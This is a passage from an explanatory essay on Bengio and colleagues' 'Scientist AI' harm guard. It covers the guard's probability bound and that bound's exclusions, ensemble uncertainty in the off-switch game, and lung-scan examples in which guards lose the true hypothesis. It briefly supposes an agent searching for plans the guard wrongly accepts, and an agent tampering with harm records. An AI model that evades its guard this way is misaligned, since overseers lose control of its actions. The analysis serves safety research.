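Their design first rewrites the training text to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". A network then learns to approximate the posterior probability of any statement, given the rewritten text. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, which should keep the network from learning to steer events. A guard uses the network's predictions to withhold any answer or block any action that would raise the estimated odds of harm too much.

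The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would let serious harm through the guard:

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \;\le\; C \times R$$

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with the same training loss, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small because the harms they consider require many coordinated underestimates, which are rare by chance and which training does not reward. They have not measured either number for a real network.

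The theorem's exclusions matter most to someone who has to judge an uncertainty estimate. The theorem does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or compute, and most of the failures described in earlier sections are of this kind. It also measures safety by the posterior rather than by the truth. The paper calls it "a separate, credible question" whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to reveal a hazard.

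According to a further result, a network given enough computation will almost never be highly confident where the posterior is not. This rarity is measured over the queries the network is likely to meet. An agent that searches for plans the guard will accept may find the rare exceptions, as optimisers find errors in reward models. Bengio and colleagues leave adversarial queries to future work.

No published system implements the full design. The 2026 paper lists requirements for rewriting the training text but gives no algorithm. LawZero says it expects the Scientist AI to provide guardrails for other systems, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) describes the guardrail as still under construction. The ten-action gambling problem remains the main test of the bound on harm.

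### Whether the true hypothesis keeps its weight

If an agent uses the disagreement among an ensemble of reward models as its σ in the off-switch game, σ measures how far the training procedure leaves the scores undetermined. It omits doubt about whether the training labels represent what people value, because every model is trained as if they do.

Suppose each human rating equals the true value of an answer, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2, plus a constant bias because people like flattery. The size of this bias is unknown, and a reasonable prior for it also has a standard deviation of 2. An ensemble of models, each trained on a separate sample of 10,000 ratings, would disagree by only about 0.02. The uncertainty about the true value would still be 2, because more ratings cannot separate the true value from the bias. If the estimate of the true value has a mean of 1, asking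 a person who can judge that value would gain 0.40, but the ensemble's disagreement implies a gain of practically zero.

Inverse reward design avoids this mistake by modelling the gap between what the designer wrote and what she meant. But its model of that gap is simple, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the designer's systematic errors to later work.

Defenders of Bayesian caution can reply that a guard only needs the true hypothesis to keep enough weight to trigger a veto, even if the guard cannot identify which hypothesis is true. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with two theories, one about harm and one about *recorded* harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so the ratio of their posteriors never changes. A guard with a small enough α keeps both theories under consideration. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harm,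 the guard can block the first attempt to tamper.

The reply also works for the lung scans if the guard is ideal and gives the tissue rule and the mark rule equal priors. The training data fit both rules equally well, so their probabilities stay equal. When a sick patient's scan has no mark, the tissue rule predicts disease and the guard refers the patient to a doctor. The guard would correctly keep making these referrals however many more scans it got from the same two sites.

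A guard made of trained networks can give the tissue rule a veto only if at least one of the networks has learned it. If one training run in 20 learns the rule, an ensemble of five has only a 23% chance of including it, and it takes 59 networks to reach 95%. If the mark is so easy to learn that every run relies on it, adding networks doesn't help, and the approximation gives the tissue rule no weight even though it has half of the exact posterior.

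Even exact inference can discard the right rule if the candidate theories are too simple. Suppose diseased tissue is slightly harder to recognise than the mark, so the tissue rule gives each correct label a probability of 99.0% and the mark rule gives it 99.9%. After 1,000 scans, the odds against the tissue rule are about 8,500 to 1, and a guard with α = 0.001 drops it. In a fuller theory, the hospital would determine both who gets scanned and which scans have a mark. This theory would predict the training labels as well as the mark rule does and still predict disease for the sick patient at the clinic. The guarantee protects this patient only if the candidates included that theory from the start.
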